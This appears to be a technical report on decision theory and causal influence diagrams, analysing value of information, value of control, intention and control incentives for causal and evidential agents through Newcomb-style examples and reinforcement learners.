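An agent that observes before acting can choose the best action for each observation instead of one action for all of them, so its expected utility is at least as high as without observing.

Skyrms lists the proof's assumptions. Looking must not change the relevant facts, as testing whether a match is dry by lighting it does. The agent must be certain that it will update by conditioning on what it finds and will then choose the best action. The theory must also weigh the possible states by probabilities that do not depend on the action, as Savage's decision theory does. A CID meets all these conditions. EDT violates the last one, because it weighs the findings by P(e | D=d) when it chooses without looking first.

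### Seeing the prediction first

The table compares each kind of agent's average payoff in the opaque version of Newcomb's problem with its average payoff in the version from the previous section, where the agent sees the contents and the predictor forecasts how the agent will respond to a full box.

| Agent | Box closed | Box open | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | $11,000 | $11,000 | $0 |
| EDT | $990,000 | $11,000 | −$979,000 |
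| Updateless | $990,000 | $990,010 | +$10 |

A CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not it sees the prediction, so seeing it has no value. The CID with no arrow between decision and prediction gives the same result. The updateless agent gains $10 from seeing the prediction because the predictor wrongly leaves the box empty 1% of the time, and the agent can take the $1,000 when it sees the empty box.

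The EDT agent would still get $990,000 by following the rule of taking one box whatever it sees. Looking does not remove that rule from the set of possible rules, so the argument about larger sets remains valid. But the agent chooses an action after seeing the contents instead of choosing a rule in advance, and it then always takes both boxes. Ahmed and Salow use the name Equivalence for the assumption that choosing after learning the answer leads to the same outcome as choosing in advance how to respond to each answer. They do not discuss Newcomb's problem, but the EDT agent's loss occurs because this assumption fails.

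There is also a gap in the definition. In a SCIM, one can add an information link and leave everything else alone, because the decision has no function of its own to adjust. When a predictor examines the decision rule, adding a link changes what it examines. Without the link, a rule is a single action. With it, a rule contains a response to a full box and a response to an empty one, and the modeller must say which response the predictor forecasts. Suppose it forecasts the response to an empty box instead, and fills the box if it expects the agent to take one. The best rule is then to take one box if the second is empty and both if it is full, which is worth

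0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,990

Looking at the same box is now worth $990 to an updateless agent instead of $10. The EDT agent takes both boxes whatever it sees, and still loses $979,000.

### Paying not to know

Skyrms uses a peek under the opaque box to show that Good's theorem fails for EDT. The experimenter offers the peek and warns that the predictions are just as accurate for people who receive the offer. An EDT agent foresees that it will take both boxes after peeking, whatever it sees. Peeking is therefore evidence that the opaque box is empty, so the agent declines the offer.

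*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a post on the philosophy blog at umsu.de, shows why the argument fails for EDT. The argument assumes that each finding is as likely given that the agent looks as it is given that the agent takes any particular action without looking. With a 99% accurate predictor, the chance of an empty box is 1% given that the agent takes one box without looking and about 99% given that it looks. The post also shows that Good's formula can greatly overvalue looking. An agent that is sure it will decline to look and take one box is almost sure that the box is full. Using that probability, the formula values looking at close to $1,001,000, the payoff for taking both boxes when that box is full.

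Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, describe a version in which experimenters will reveal the contents unless the agent pays them $1. EDT recommends paying, and with the figures above it would recommend paying any fee below $979,000. The paper refers to earlier discussions of such cases by Frank Arntzenius in 2008 and by Ahmed and Huw Price in 2012.

Isaacs and Levinstein oppose EDT, but they do not think this case is a strong objection to it. The agent is paying to prevent a later choice that it already regards as a mistake. It would rather commit to taking one box without paying, but the experimenters do not offer that option.

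CDT agents can be in the same position. Maher (1990) shows that CDT may recommend against free observations if the agent knows it will go on using CDT afterwards. In a simple example from the blog post, a psychologist works out which of two boxes an agent would take if she had no evidence about either, and puts $1 in that box. A bystander who saw the dollar go in offers her a note naming the box, and she is 90% confident that the note is true. She can expect to get the dollar if she ignores the note, but only 90 cents if she reads it, because she will then follow it. No CID represents this problem, because the boxes' contents depend on her disposition without depending on her action.

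Maher also proves that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control its future choices. Such control would let an EDT agent accept the peek, since it could commit to taking one box. But control would not always be enough, because looking can itself be bad news, as in Pearl's example of the patient who avoids the doctor.

Isaacs and Levinstein construct a case in which no later choice depends on the information. Captors toss a fair coin and will torture their prisoner, John, if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be red after tails and 10% likely after heads. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. He forgets each round after it ends, and he is certain that he always decides the same way. He now sees a red light and doesn't know which round it is.

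If he does not pay, he believes the chance of torture is 90%. If he pays, the light may be a genuine signal or the result of an earlier payment. The sequence could be red and red, with a 90% chance of torture, or green and red, with a 50% chance. His probability of torture is then between 50% and 90%, so EDT recommends paying, although the payment cannot affect the coin. CDT and FDT both recommend keeping the dollar.

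This is stronger evidence against EDT than the peek, but it relies on a disputed view of how people should assign probabilities when they don't know what time it is. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that on one rival view, paying does not lower the probability of torture, so their argument fails.

Free information can do harm even without a predictor or a symptomatic act. Ahmed and Salow imagine a dial with 60 unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. She can bet that the hand is on an odd position or that it is on an even one. Each bet costs 60 cents and pays $1, so neither is worth buying before she looks. If she looks when the hand is on 53, her evidence leaves 52, 53 and 54. Two of these are even, so she bets on even and loses. She buys the losing bet wherever the hand is, so looking always costs her 60 cents. An information link in a CID excludes this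 case because it gives the policy an exact value to respond to. If that value were "52, 53 or 54", the policy could bet on odd.

### A coin that affects nothing

The following example is original to this report. The agent sees the result of a fair coin toss before choosing. The predictor has already forecast, with 99% accuracy, what the agent would do if it saw heads. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take one box. It made no forecast for tails. The coin does not affect the contents of either box.

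The CID is

Coin → Decision → Payoff ← Prediction

The decision blocks the only path from the coin to the payoff, so the coin is nonrequisite. By the theorems above, it has no value of information and no response incentive. The agent takes both boxes whichever way the coin lands.

An EDT agent that sees heads is in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so it takes one box. If it sees tails, its action shows how it responds to tails, but the predictor forecast only its response to heads. If the agent treats the two responses as independent, the chance q that the opaque box is full is the same for both actions. Taking both boxes then has an expected payoff $1,000 higher, so the agent takes both. Its decision therefore depends on the coin, which the CID criterion classifies as useless.

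The independence has to be almost exact at these stakes. Let g be the difference that taking one box on tails, instead of two, makes to the probability that the agent would take one on heads. EDT favours one box on tails when

0.98 × g × $1,000,000 > $1,000

This holds once g is above about 0.1 percentage points. Most agents would expect their responses to the two faces of an irrelevant coin to be closely related, so they would take one box on both. The example works for a much wider range of g if the prize in the opaque box is $2,000 instead of $1,000,000. EDT then still takes one box on heads, but it takes both boxes on tails unless g is above 51 percentage points.

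An updateless agent needs no beliefs about how its responses are related, because a rule specifies both. At the original stakes the four rules have these values:

| On heads | On tails | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one | Take one | $990,000 |
| Take one | Take both | $990,500 |
| Take both | Take one | $10,500 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |

The best rule collects the extra $1,000 on tails, when the predictor has made no forecast. If the agent could not see the coin, the predictor would forecast its single choice, and the agent could expect at most $990,000. Seeing the coin is therefore worth $500 to an updateless agent and to an EDT agent that treats its responses as independent. It is worth nothing to a CDT agent, which takes both boxes regardless.

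### The path through the decision

The missing dependence appears once the graph has a node for the decision rule. Leaving out the other mechanism variables, the new path is

Coin → Decision ← Decision rule → Prediction → Payoff

The decision is a collider on this path, and the test for requisite observations conditions on the decision, so the path is open. In the grade example, gender's path also opened at the predicted grade, but it was blocked at the high school, which the program had observed. Here the agent has not observed its decision rule, so the decision rule does not block the path.

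The coin determines which part of the agent's rule an action reveals. If the agent took one box after heads, its rule is to take one box on heads, and the opaque box is 99% likely to be full. If it took one box after tails, its response to heads remains unknown, and an agent that considers both responses equally likely puts the chance of a full box at 50%. The expected payoff of taking one box therefore depends on the coin.

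One step in Everitt and colleagues' proof that nonrequisite variables have no value is that a new information link cannot open a path to utility. This holds in a CID because the agent observes every parent of the decision. Adding the decision rule as an unobserved parent invalidates the step.

A natural candidate for a wider criterion, again this report's own, is to apply the same test in the extended graph:

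1. Draw the decision rule as an unobserved parent of the decision, with arrows to whatever it affects other than through the action.
2. Add an information link from X to the decision if there isn't one already.
3. Find the utility nodes that are d-connected to the decision given all the observations, including X.
4. Check whether X is d-connected to any of these utility nodes given the decision and the other observations.

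The published criterion considers only utility nodes downstream of the decision. The third step replaces this restriction because an action can be evidence about a utility it does not affect. In an ordinary CID, the observations block every back-door path, so the two conditions select the same nodes and the candidate criterion reduces to the published one.

Half of what we want from the candidate is easy to prove. If X is d-separated from all the utility nodes found in the third step, their expected values given the action and the other observations are the same for every value of X. The remaining utility nodes have the same expected value for every action. EDT therefore ranks the actions in the same order whatever X is, and the agent can ignore X when choosing. The proof assumes that every action has positive probability after every observation. The agent may still gain or lose by observing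 X, because adding the link can change what the predictor forecasts.

The candidate rules out much less than the original. If the decision rule has any open path to utility apart from the action, every observation is d-connected to utility through the decision. Suppose a tutoring company inspects the grade-prediction program's rule to decide which students to help. This adds a path from the rule through tutoring to grades, so gender is now d-connected to accuracy. The graph alone no longer guarantees that the program has no incentive to respond to gender.

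Completeness remains unproved. A proof would have to show that every extended graph in which X passes the test has a model in which EDT's choice must depend on X. The coin example is such a model for one graph. The published construction cannot be applied directly, because it relies on the modeller choosing a function for each collider, and here the collider is the decision, whose function the agent chooses.

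D-connection may also overstate the dependence. Carey and colleagues point out that when an agent follows a deterministic policy, conditioning on a decision's inputs also fixes the decision, which creates independences that ordinary d-separation misses. The extended graph has a similar constraint when the decision rule does not randomise, because the rule and the observations together fix the action.

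A proof would also have to specify what the agent may believe about its own rule. If the agent is certain that it takes one box on heads, it learns nothing from doing so, and its choice depends on what it would infer from taking both. The box is probably empty if taking both would show that the agent follows a different rule. If taking both would only be a mistake in carrying out the same rule, the box is probably still full and taking both looks better. A theorem that allows any beliefs about the rule would be easier to prove than one that requires the beliefs to fit what the agent actually does.

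Even for causal agents, completeness is not fully settled for graphs with more than one decision. It holds for graphs in which the agent remembers the important things it observed at earlier decisions. For graphs in which the agent forgets some of them, Carey and colleagues prove that one condition of the best available criterion is necessary, but leave open whether the others are.

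## Incentives to influence a variable when actions count as evidence

An agent can gain from changing a variable as well as from observing it. Everitt and colleagues define value of control as what an agent would gain if it could also set how a variable behaves. In their terms, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable when its action affects its utility through that variable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent has no such incentive on the prediction, although the prediction is an EDT agent's only reason to take one box.

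### What control would be worth

In a SCIM, a function determines each chance variable from its parents and its noise. To find the value of control over X, suppose that the agent can replace this function with any other function g of the same inputs. X has value of control if the replacement can raise the expected utility of the best policy:

max over π of E_π[U] < max over π and g of E_π[U_g]

Here U_g is the utility once g is in place. Everitt and colleagues (2019) cite Shachter and Heckerman, who describe the value of control as the most one should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to provide that control.

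The calorie program from earlier gets 80% of its recommendations right. A wizard who controlled physical activity could make every user active, and the program would then be right every time by telling everyone to eat more. A wizard who controlled the step count could make it match activity exactly, which would also raise the success rate to 100%. The step count is useful only as information, so the wizard has to control how it depends on activity. Fixing it at "high" for everybody would remove that information and lower the success rate to 50%.

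A graph admits value of control for X exactly when a directed path from X to a utility node remains after deleting the information links from all nonrequisite observations. Suppose the program also receives an estimate of walking distance calculated from the step count alone. The estimate adds no information to the step count, so we delete its link, which leaves no path from the estimate to fitness. A change to X can affect utility only through an observation that some optimal policy ignores if no path remains. When there is a path, one can always build a model in which control over X either raises utility directly or gives the agent better information.

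A variable can provide useful information about utility without having value of control. In another of the 2019 examples, exercise makes a user's gym clothes dirty. Seeing the clothes could help the program infer how active the user is, but dirtying them would not make the user fitter.

Value of control also doesn't require the agent to have any influence over the variable, since Carey describes it as covering the agent's need to influence a variable but not its ability to do so. For example, a recommender system rewarded for clicks would benefit from controlling the opinions its users held before it showed them anything, but it can't affect those.

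### What the agent's own action can control

The instrumental control incentive adds the missing ability by using a nested counterfactual, which separates one effect of an action from its other effects. Suppose the recommender can show political or apolitical posts. Its choice affects clicks directly, because some posts attract more clicks, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. Suppose also, with invented figures, that political posts are optimal and get ten clicks, but that the user would click on them only six times if she had the opinions she would have had after seeing apolitical posts. The difference of four clicks comes entirely from the effect on her opinions.

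In symbols, X_d is the value X would have had under action d, and U_{X_d} is the utility with X at that value while everything else follows from the action the agent really takes. Given the observations pa, there is an instrumental control incentive on X if some action d makes

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa]

for every optimal policy π*. Both sides concern the same user with the same noise, so the definition needs a SCIM.

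A graph admits this incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision through X to a utility node. If the decision does not affect X, then X_d equals X, and the substitution changes nothing. If X does not affect utility, the substitution changes X but not the utility. For the converse, Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every variable along the path copies the one before it, so that utility depends on the action only through X. This test doesn't require deleting any information links, because a directed path from the decision cannot return to it without forming a cycle.

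If a variable X doesn't matter to the agent, there is no control incentive on X, even if every optimal policy changes it in the same way as a side effect. Carey introduces a separate term, the impact incentive, for cases where all optimal policies shift a variable away from some baseline, whether or not the shift is useful.

### Intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition of intention that leads to the same graphical test. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action just as good. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. Bob would have no reason to start the fire if the insurer were going to pay anyway, but he would still start it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway. He therefore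 intends to get the payment but not to destroy the car.

The formal version compares the agent's policy π with an alternative π̂. The agent intends to influence the variables Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y set to the values it would have under π]

and no smaller set of variables would do. A set is necessary because someone may give to charity for three reasons, none of which would be enough alone. The definition also picks out the smallest set of noise settings, to exclude lucky accidents. If a user falls asleep with a video playing, the recommender gets its reward but did not intend to get it that way. It follows that an agent cannot intend an outcome that would be the same under all of its policies.

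Carey calls this additive intent, because it gives the alternative policy the benefit of the outcome. He also defines a subtractive version, which removes the benefit from the agent's own policy and tests whether that policy then does no better than the alternative. Both versions have the same graphical criterion.

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention for systems whose beliefs and goals we can't inspect. A system intended an outcome if it changes its behaviour when an experimenter guarantees that outcome. When they asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. By this test, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user. The two definitions agree if the system follows an optimal policy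 under every intervention and changes its policy only when it gains by doing so.

### Why an EDT agent takes one box

The prediction in Newcomb's problem is not downstream of the decision, so the path criterion rules out both an instrumental control incentive on it and an intention to influence it. This is correct for a CDT agent, which takes both boxes whatever it thinks the predictor did. But an EDT agent's only reason to take one box is that doing so is evidence about the prediction.

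The following analysis is original to this report. It assumes a 99% accurate predictor and the usual stakes, and separates the agent's action from what the action reveals about the opaque box.

| | Box filled as for one-boxers (99% full) | Box filled as for two-boxers (1% full) |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $990,000 | $10,000 |
| Agent takes both | $991,000 | $11,000 |

An EDT agent compares the top left entry with the bottom right one, and prefers one box by $979,000. Holding the action fixed and changing only the contents of the opaque box gives a difference of $980,000 in either row. Holding the contents fixed and changing only the action gives −$1,000 in either column. The $979,000 is therefore the sum of $980,000 through the prediction and −$1,000 directly from the action. The order of the two steps doesn't matter, because the payoff is the sum of what the agent takes from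 each box.

The table also satisfies the inequalities for both kinds of intent. An agent that took both boxes with a one-boxer's chance of a full box would expect $991,000, more than the $990,000 from taking one box. An agent that took one box with a two-boxer's chance would expect $10,000, less than the $11,000 from taking both. The formal definitions still rule out intent, because they use the values that the prediction would have under different policies, and in a CID these are all the same.

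Ward and colleagues' behavioural test gives a different answer. Suppose an experimenter guarantees that the opaque box will hold whatever it would have held if the agent had taken one box. An EDT agent then switches to taking both, so by this test it had intended to have the box filled. This is consistent with their theorem, which assumes that the agent's policy is optimal in the causal model. Taking both boxes is optimal in that model, but an EDT agent takes one.

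The formal definition is closer to how people use the word "intend". An EDT agent that doesn't stroke a kitten, because stroking it would be evidence that the agent has the parasite, does not intend to rid itself of the parasite. But a designer who wants to predict the agent's behavior has to know its reasons, including those that are not intentions to cause anything.

### Control over the prediction

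Value of control applies to the prediction because the prediction affects the payoff. But the value depends on the agent's decision theory. If the agent could set the prediction, it would choose the one that fills the opaque box. Its action would then not be evidence about the contents, so a CDT agent and an EDT agent would each take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

An outside observer who knows how accurate the predictor is expects a CDT agent to get $11,000 without the wizard and an EDT agent to get $990,000. Control of the prediction is therefore worth $990,000 to the CDT agent but only $11,000 to the EDT agent. Of the EDT agent's gain, $10,000 comes from correcting the predictor's occasional mistakes and $1,000 from also taking the clear box. The EDT agent cares more about the evidence its action provides about the prediction, but it gains less from controlling the prediction because it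 already gets most of the benefit without control.

A CDT agent might disagree with the observer's figure. If it assigns probability q to the box being full before it considers its own choice, it values control at (1 − q) × $1,000,000, or about $333,000 when q is two-thirds.

The definition of value of control must also change to yield the observer's figures. It compares the best policy with control to the best policy without it. Once the prediction depends on the agent's decision rule, the best policy without control is to take one box, which is worth $990,000, and control is worth $11,000 whichever theory the agent follows. The definition gives control a value of $990,000 for the CDT agent only if it uses the policy that agent would actually follow instead of the best one.

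An EDT agent can benefit from making an observation less informative, whereas in a CID, control over an observation that matters only as information is useful only for making it more informative. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem sees the contents of the boxes on a screen. If the screen is accurate, an EDT agent takes both boxes and expects $11,000. If the agent could fix the screen to always show a full box, it would learn nothing from the screen. It would then take one box and expect $990,000, provided that the predictor took the change into account. Control over the screen is therefore worth $979,000 to the agent.

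The graphical criterion itself fails in the coin example from the previous section, where the predictor forecasts only how the agent would respond to heads and the coin affects nothing else. The coin is nonrequisite in the CID, so its information link is deleted and the criterion implies that control over the coin has no value. But an EDT agent that treats its responses to heads and tails as independent expects $990,500 with a fair coin and $991,000 if a wizard makes the coin always land tails, so control is worth $500 to it. With the coin always landing tails, the agent takes the clear box every time, while the predictor still fills the opaque box for an agent that would have taken one box on heads. One way to avoid the error is to delete only the links that fail the wider test proposed in the previous section, which keeps the link from the coin.

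### A log entry that affects nothing

The control incentive needs a different repair, because its path has to begin at the decision. An obvious idea is to replace causal effects with statistical associations throughout. Let d be the action the agent takes and d′ an alternative. An associational measure of the incentive on X would be

Σₓ [P(x | d) − P(x | d′)] × E[U | d, x]

The first factor is how much more likely each value of X is given d than given d′. The second is the utility the agent expects if it takes d and learns that value of X. When X is the prediction, taking one box raises the chance of a full box by 98 percentage points, and a full box is worth $1,000,000 more than an empty one, so the measure correctly gives $980,000.

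Now suppose that the predictor writes each prediction in a log that nobody reads:

Log entry ← Prediction → Payoff

The log entry always matches the prediction, so it has the same association with the agent's action and with the payoff, and the associational measure is again $980,000. But changing the entry would gain the agent nothing, because the money in the box would stay the same. The entry is like the dirty gym clothes, which are a sign of fitness but don't contribute to it. The problem remains when the copy is imperfect. If the log is wrong 10% of the time, the measure falls to about $64,000, which is still far from zero.

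A designer using this measure would conclude that the agent has a reason to tamper with the log and with any other record that matched the prediction, even if nobody cared about that record.

### Evidence on one side, causation on the other

A better measure uses evidence for the connection between the action and X but causation for the connection between X and utility. This mixed measure, also original to this report, is

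Σₓ [P(x | d, obs) − P(x | d′, obs)] × E[U_{d,x} | d, obs]

where obs is what the agent has observed, and U_{d,x} is the utility if someone set X to x while the action stayed at d. The order matters here. One first updates on the action and the observations, and only then sets X. In the opposite order, setting a hidden cause of the action could change what the action reveals about other things, and the measure might find an incentive on a variable that has no effect on utility.

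With the agent taking one box, the three measures give these results.

| Measure | Prediction | Log entry |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental control incentive | $0 | $0 |
| Associational measure | $980,000 | $980,000 |
| Mixed measure | $980,000 | $0 |

The mixed measure gives zero for the log entry because an agent that takes one box expects $990,000 whatever anyone writes in the log.

The measure also works for the smoking lesion. With the invented figures from earlier, EDT values abstaining at −20 and smoking at −40. The probability of the lesion is 80% given smoking and 20% given abstaining, and the lesion raises the chance of cancer, which has a utility of −100, by 50 percentage points. The measure for the lesion is therefore 0.6 × 0.5 × 100 = 30 units. Subtracting the 10 units of pleasure from smoking leaves the 20 units by which EDT prefers abstaining. If the agent notices the craving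 through which the lesion works, the probability of the lesion is the same for both actions, so the measure falls to zero and the agent smokes.

A variable has to meet two graphical conditions before the mixed measure can differ from zero:

1. X is d-connected to the decision given the observations.
2. A directed path leads from X to a utility node without passing through the decision.

If the first condition fails, the two probabilities in the brackets are equal. If the second fails, setting X makes no difference to utility once the action is fixed, so the expected utility is the same for every x and the differences in probability, which always sum to zero, cancel out.

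In an ordinary CID with one decision, these conditions reduce to the published criterion. The observations block all back-door paths, so the only unobserved variables d-connected to the decision are downstream of it. X must then lie on a directed path from the decision to utility. In Newcomb's problem, the conditions allow an incentive to influence the prediction but not the log entry. It remains to be proved whether every graph that meets both conditions has a model with a nonzero measure.

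The mixed measure has a defect even for causal agents. Suppose a program can wire a heater to come on in either cold or warm weather, cold and warm days are equally common, and the program is rewarded for heating on cold days. The heater runs half the time under either wiring, so the probabilities in the brackets are equal and the measure is zero. But the nested counterfactual shows a clear incentive to control the heater, because it compares what the heater would do on the same day under each wiring.

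One can correct this by calculating the measure separately for cold and warm days and then averaging. The weather is safe to hold fixed because the program's action is not evidence about it. In Newcomb's problem, holding the agent's predisposition fixed would make the prediction independent of the action and eliminate the $980,000. A full definition would therefore have to specify which background causes to hold fixed, and this choice is harder when the action is evidence about a cause that affects both X and utility.

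We don't need the mixed measure for agents that choose a decision rule by its effects. If we treat the rule as the decision, the prediction is downstream of it, and the published definition applies. Replacing the prediction for a one-boxer with the prediction for a two-boxer then lowers the expected payoff from $990,000 to $10,000, while replacing the log entry doesn't change the payoff. We may still need the mixed measure for an updateless EDT agent, because its rule can be evidence about something the rule does not affect, as in Neal's version of the smoking lesion.

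The result therefore depends on which part of a system we treat as making the decision. Carey finds the same problem among causal agents, using the example of a learning system that estimates the future reward of each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. If we treat the reward itself as the system's goal, the system may have an incentive to influence the later states that produce the reward. If we treat the component that picks the highest estimate as making the decision, its influence on those states is only a side effect, even though the physical system is the same.

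### Can a causal concept describe an agent that ignores causes?

The mixed measure suggests that Everitt and colleagues' 2019 remark, that value of control makes sense only for agents that reason causally, is too strong. An EDT agent does not calculate the effects of interventions, but the person modelling it can. They can use the agent's beliefs to work out what its action reveals about X, and the causal graph to work out how X affects the payoff.

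This causal knowledge can also help predict what the agent would do with new options. Suppose an EDT agent planning to take one box can pay $1 to press a button that changes the log entry to "one box". If it knows what the button does, its probability that the opaque box is full is 99% whether or not it presses the button, so it keeps the dollar. But it would pay up to $11,000 for a button that fills the opaque box, since it could then take both boxes. The agent only conditions on its actions in both cases, yet it distinguishes a cause of the payoff from a mere sign of it.

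The prediction can fail if pressing the button is evidence. Suppose people who edit the log are slightly more likely to have been predicted to take one box, even among those who take one. If pressing raises the chance of a full box by more than one in a million, EDT recommends paying the dollar. The agent then edits the log because editing is evidence that it was predicted to take one box. The log entry still does nothing, and its mixed measure is still zero. To anticipate this, a modeller would have to add the button to the agent's options and apply the measure again, this time to the prediction of the agent's choice.

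An agent may also have the wrong conditional probabilities. If it has only seen unedited logs, it knows entries of "one box" go with full boxes, but it has no data on what happens after someone changes an entry. It might assume the correlation still holds and pay for the button. A causal reasoner could make a similar mistake if it had the wrong graph. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that incentives often depend as much on an agent's beliefs as on reality.

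So the 2019 remark is mistaken if it means that nobody can define value of control for an EDT agent, since an observer can calculate how much better the agent would do if it had control. But Everitt and colleagues also wanted incentives to predict behaviour, and for this purpose the remark is partly right. An EDT agent that would benefit from control might still not try to get it, because the attempt itself may be evidence of a good or bad outcome.

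### Recent work on causation and value

Later research on these concepts has kept the causal assumption. Ward and colleagues require an intended outcome to be an effect of the agent's decision, at least in the agent's own model. Carey's 2024 thesis discusses several limitations of causal incentive concepts, such as the difficulty of measuring counterfactuals and the strength of an incentive, but not agents that reason non-causally.

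Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, examines how causal beliefs should constrain what an agent values. It is not a theory of incentives for EDT agents, but it bears on the causal half of the mixed measure. Vassend defines the value of x given y as what x adds once y is in place:

u(x | y) = u(x, y) − u(y)

Vassend's condition is that once we know a variable's direct effects, the value it adds does not depend on anything else, except possibly its causes. For example, the value of giving a patient an antibiotic can depend on whether the patient has a risk factor for an adverse reaction, because both the drug and the risk factor affect the chance of a reaction. If we learn that the supposed risk factor has no effect on reactions and shares no other effects with the drug, the value of giving the drug should no longer depend on it. Vassend summarizes the idea by saying that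 probability flows from causes to effects, while value flows from effects back to causes.

The graph must include every shared effect of its variables, or the condition can give the wrong answer. Vassend derives the condition from three assumptions, two of which draw on CDT. One is that an intervention does not change the values assigned within any part of the graph it leaves intact. The other is that the value of an intervention should depend only on its effects and on what influences them. He says the condition does not commit anyone to CDT, since other assumptions might also support it.

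The log entry shows how this differs from valuing facts as news. The entry has no effects, and the payoff is not one of its causes, so Vassend's condition requires the entry to add the same value whether or not the agent already knows its payoff. An agent that values facts as news violates this condition, because it is pleased to read "one box" before it has opened the opaque box but indifferent to the entry once it has counted the money. The mixed measure satisfies the condition in this case, because the entry adds no value before or after the agent learns its payoff.

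## Which decision theory trained systems follow

The 2019 paper on causal influence diagrams says that not all agents reason causally, and cites earlier work in which Everitt and colleagues extended evidential and causal decision theory to agents that act repeatedly. That work defines non-causal agents and calculates their choices, but it does not examine any trained system. Whether training produces such agents depends on what the learner estimates and where its data come from.

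### Evidence from one action or from a whole policy

In the sequential model, an agent alternates between acting and observing, and a hidden state may influence both. The hidden state includes facts about the agent that it cannot see, such as whether it carries a parasite. The agent gives every action it might take a nonzero probability, so that it can condition on it. Write h for the history so far, a for the next action and e for the next observation. Everitt and colleagues define three theories, which predict e in different ways:

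Action-evidential: P(e | h, a)

Policy-evidential: P(e | h, a, the rest of the policy)

Causal: P(e | h, do(a))

There is only one causal version because intervening on later actions gives no evidence about earlier observations.

The two evidential versions disagree in a longer story about the parasite and the kitten. Half of all agents have the parasite, which lowers their utility by 10 units. Seeing a doctor removes the parasite but lowers utility by 4 units. An infected agent that stays at home has an 80% chance of falling ill at once and otherwise meets a kitten. A healthy agent that stays at home always meets the kitten. Petting the kitten adds 1 unit, and 80% of infected agents pet it, compared with 20% of healthy ones. Neither evidential agent would pet the kitten.

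The action-evidential agent puts the chance of falling ill at once at 40%. If it meets the kitten and leaves it alone, its chance of having the parasite is 1 in 21. Staying at home is therefore worth

0.4 × (−10) + 0.6 × (−10/21) ≈ −4.3

so the agent pays 4 units for the doctor. The policy-evidential agent already counts the fact that it would leave the kitten alone. This lowers its chance of falling ill at once to 10 in 31, which makes staying at home worth about −3.5, and it does not see the doctor. The causal agent sees the doctor, and would pet a kitten if it met one.

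This result depends on how conditioning is defined, so predicting such an agent requires knowing exactly what it conditions on. Here, conditioning on a policy means keeping only the histories whose actions agree with it. An agent that falls ill at once still takes a second action, which has no consequences and agrees with the policy half the time, so conditioning discards half of those histories. Two variations that are not in the paper show how much this matters. If an ill agent had no second action to take, staying at home would be worth about −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would see the doctor. If the agent instead conditioned on being the kind of agent that would leave a kitten alone, its chance of having the parasite would be 20%, and staying at home would be worth −2.

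A single choice may also fail to reveal an agent's decision theory. In another of the paper's examples, an agent can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that fines it $2,000 for taking both boxes. The causal agent signs and then takes one box. The evidential agents refuse to sign because they will take one box anyway. An observer who saw only the choice of boxes could not distinguish them.

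An agent's behaviour also depends on how the modeller describes the problem. Suppose the modeller removes the hidden state and treats all uncertainty as chance, but keeps the probabilities of everything the agent can observe. The evidential agents behave as before, but the causal agent now agrees with the action-evidential one. Calling a system causal therefore implies something about which hidden causes it represents.

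### What trial and error measures

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error with numerical rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied what happens when those rewards depend on the learner's policy as well as its actions. In their example, if a self-driving car switched at random between careful and aggressive days, other drivers could not tell which kind of day it was, so careful driving might look best. But once everybody knows these cars are always careful, other drivers may cut them off more often.

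The learners in the study are value-based, which means that they estimate the future reward of each action in each situation and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. In the paper's version of Newcomb's problem, the clear box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the probability p with which the policy takes one box, and fills the opaque box with that probability. The expected rewards are

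One box: 10p

Both boxes: 10p + 5

The policy as a whole: p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

The best policy always takes one box and earns 10. But whatever p is, the learner finds that taking both boxes earns 5 more, so it moves towards taking both. If it converges, it always takes both boxes and earns 5.

The learner reaches CDT's answer without having a causal graph or being taught CDT, because its exploration works like a randomised experiment. It sometimes takes one box and sometimes both while the predictor responds to the same policy, so the difference in reward shows the effect of the action alone, which is what CDT uses to choose.

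Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that a value-based learner can converge only to a strongly ratifiable policy if its estimates become accurate and it eventually chooses the action with the highest estimate almost every time. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the only such policy is to always take both boxes. A learner that stops exploring can instead settle on one box, because its estimate of the reward for taking both may never become accurate.

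Which decision theory a trained system appears to follow depends as much on the predictor as on the algorithm. If the predictor predicts each action with fixed accuracy, including the outcome of any randomising, the reward depends only on the action. At the usual stakes and 99% accuracy, the same learner would learn to take one box, because that pays far more on average. So one algorithm can look like CDT when the predictor bases its prediction on the policy, and like EDT when it predicts the action itself.

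Some learners never converge to a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, Death has gone to either Damascus or Aleppo, and the agent dies if it goes to the same city. Death predicts the agent's policy and chooses each city with the same probability as the agent does. Surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Whichever city the agent chooses less often is safer, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to choose each city half of the time. But a common kind of learner, called ε-greedy, takes the action with the highest estimated reward except in a small share of trials, when it acts at random. It can never choose evenly between the cities, and if it keeps exploring, it cannot converge to any policy.

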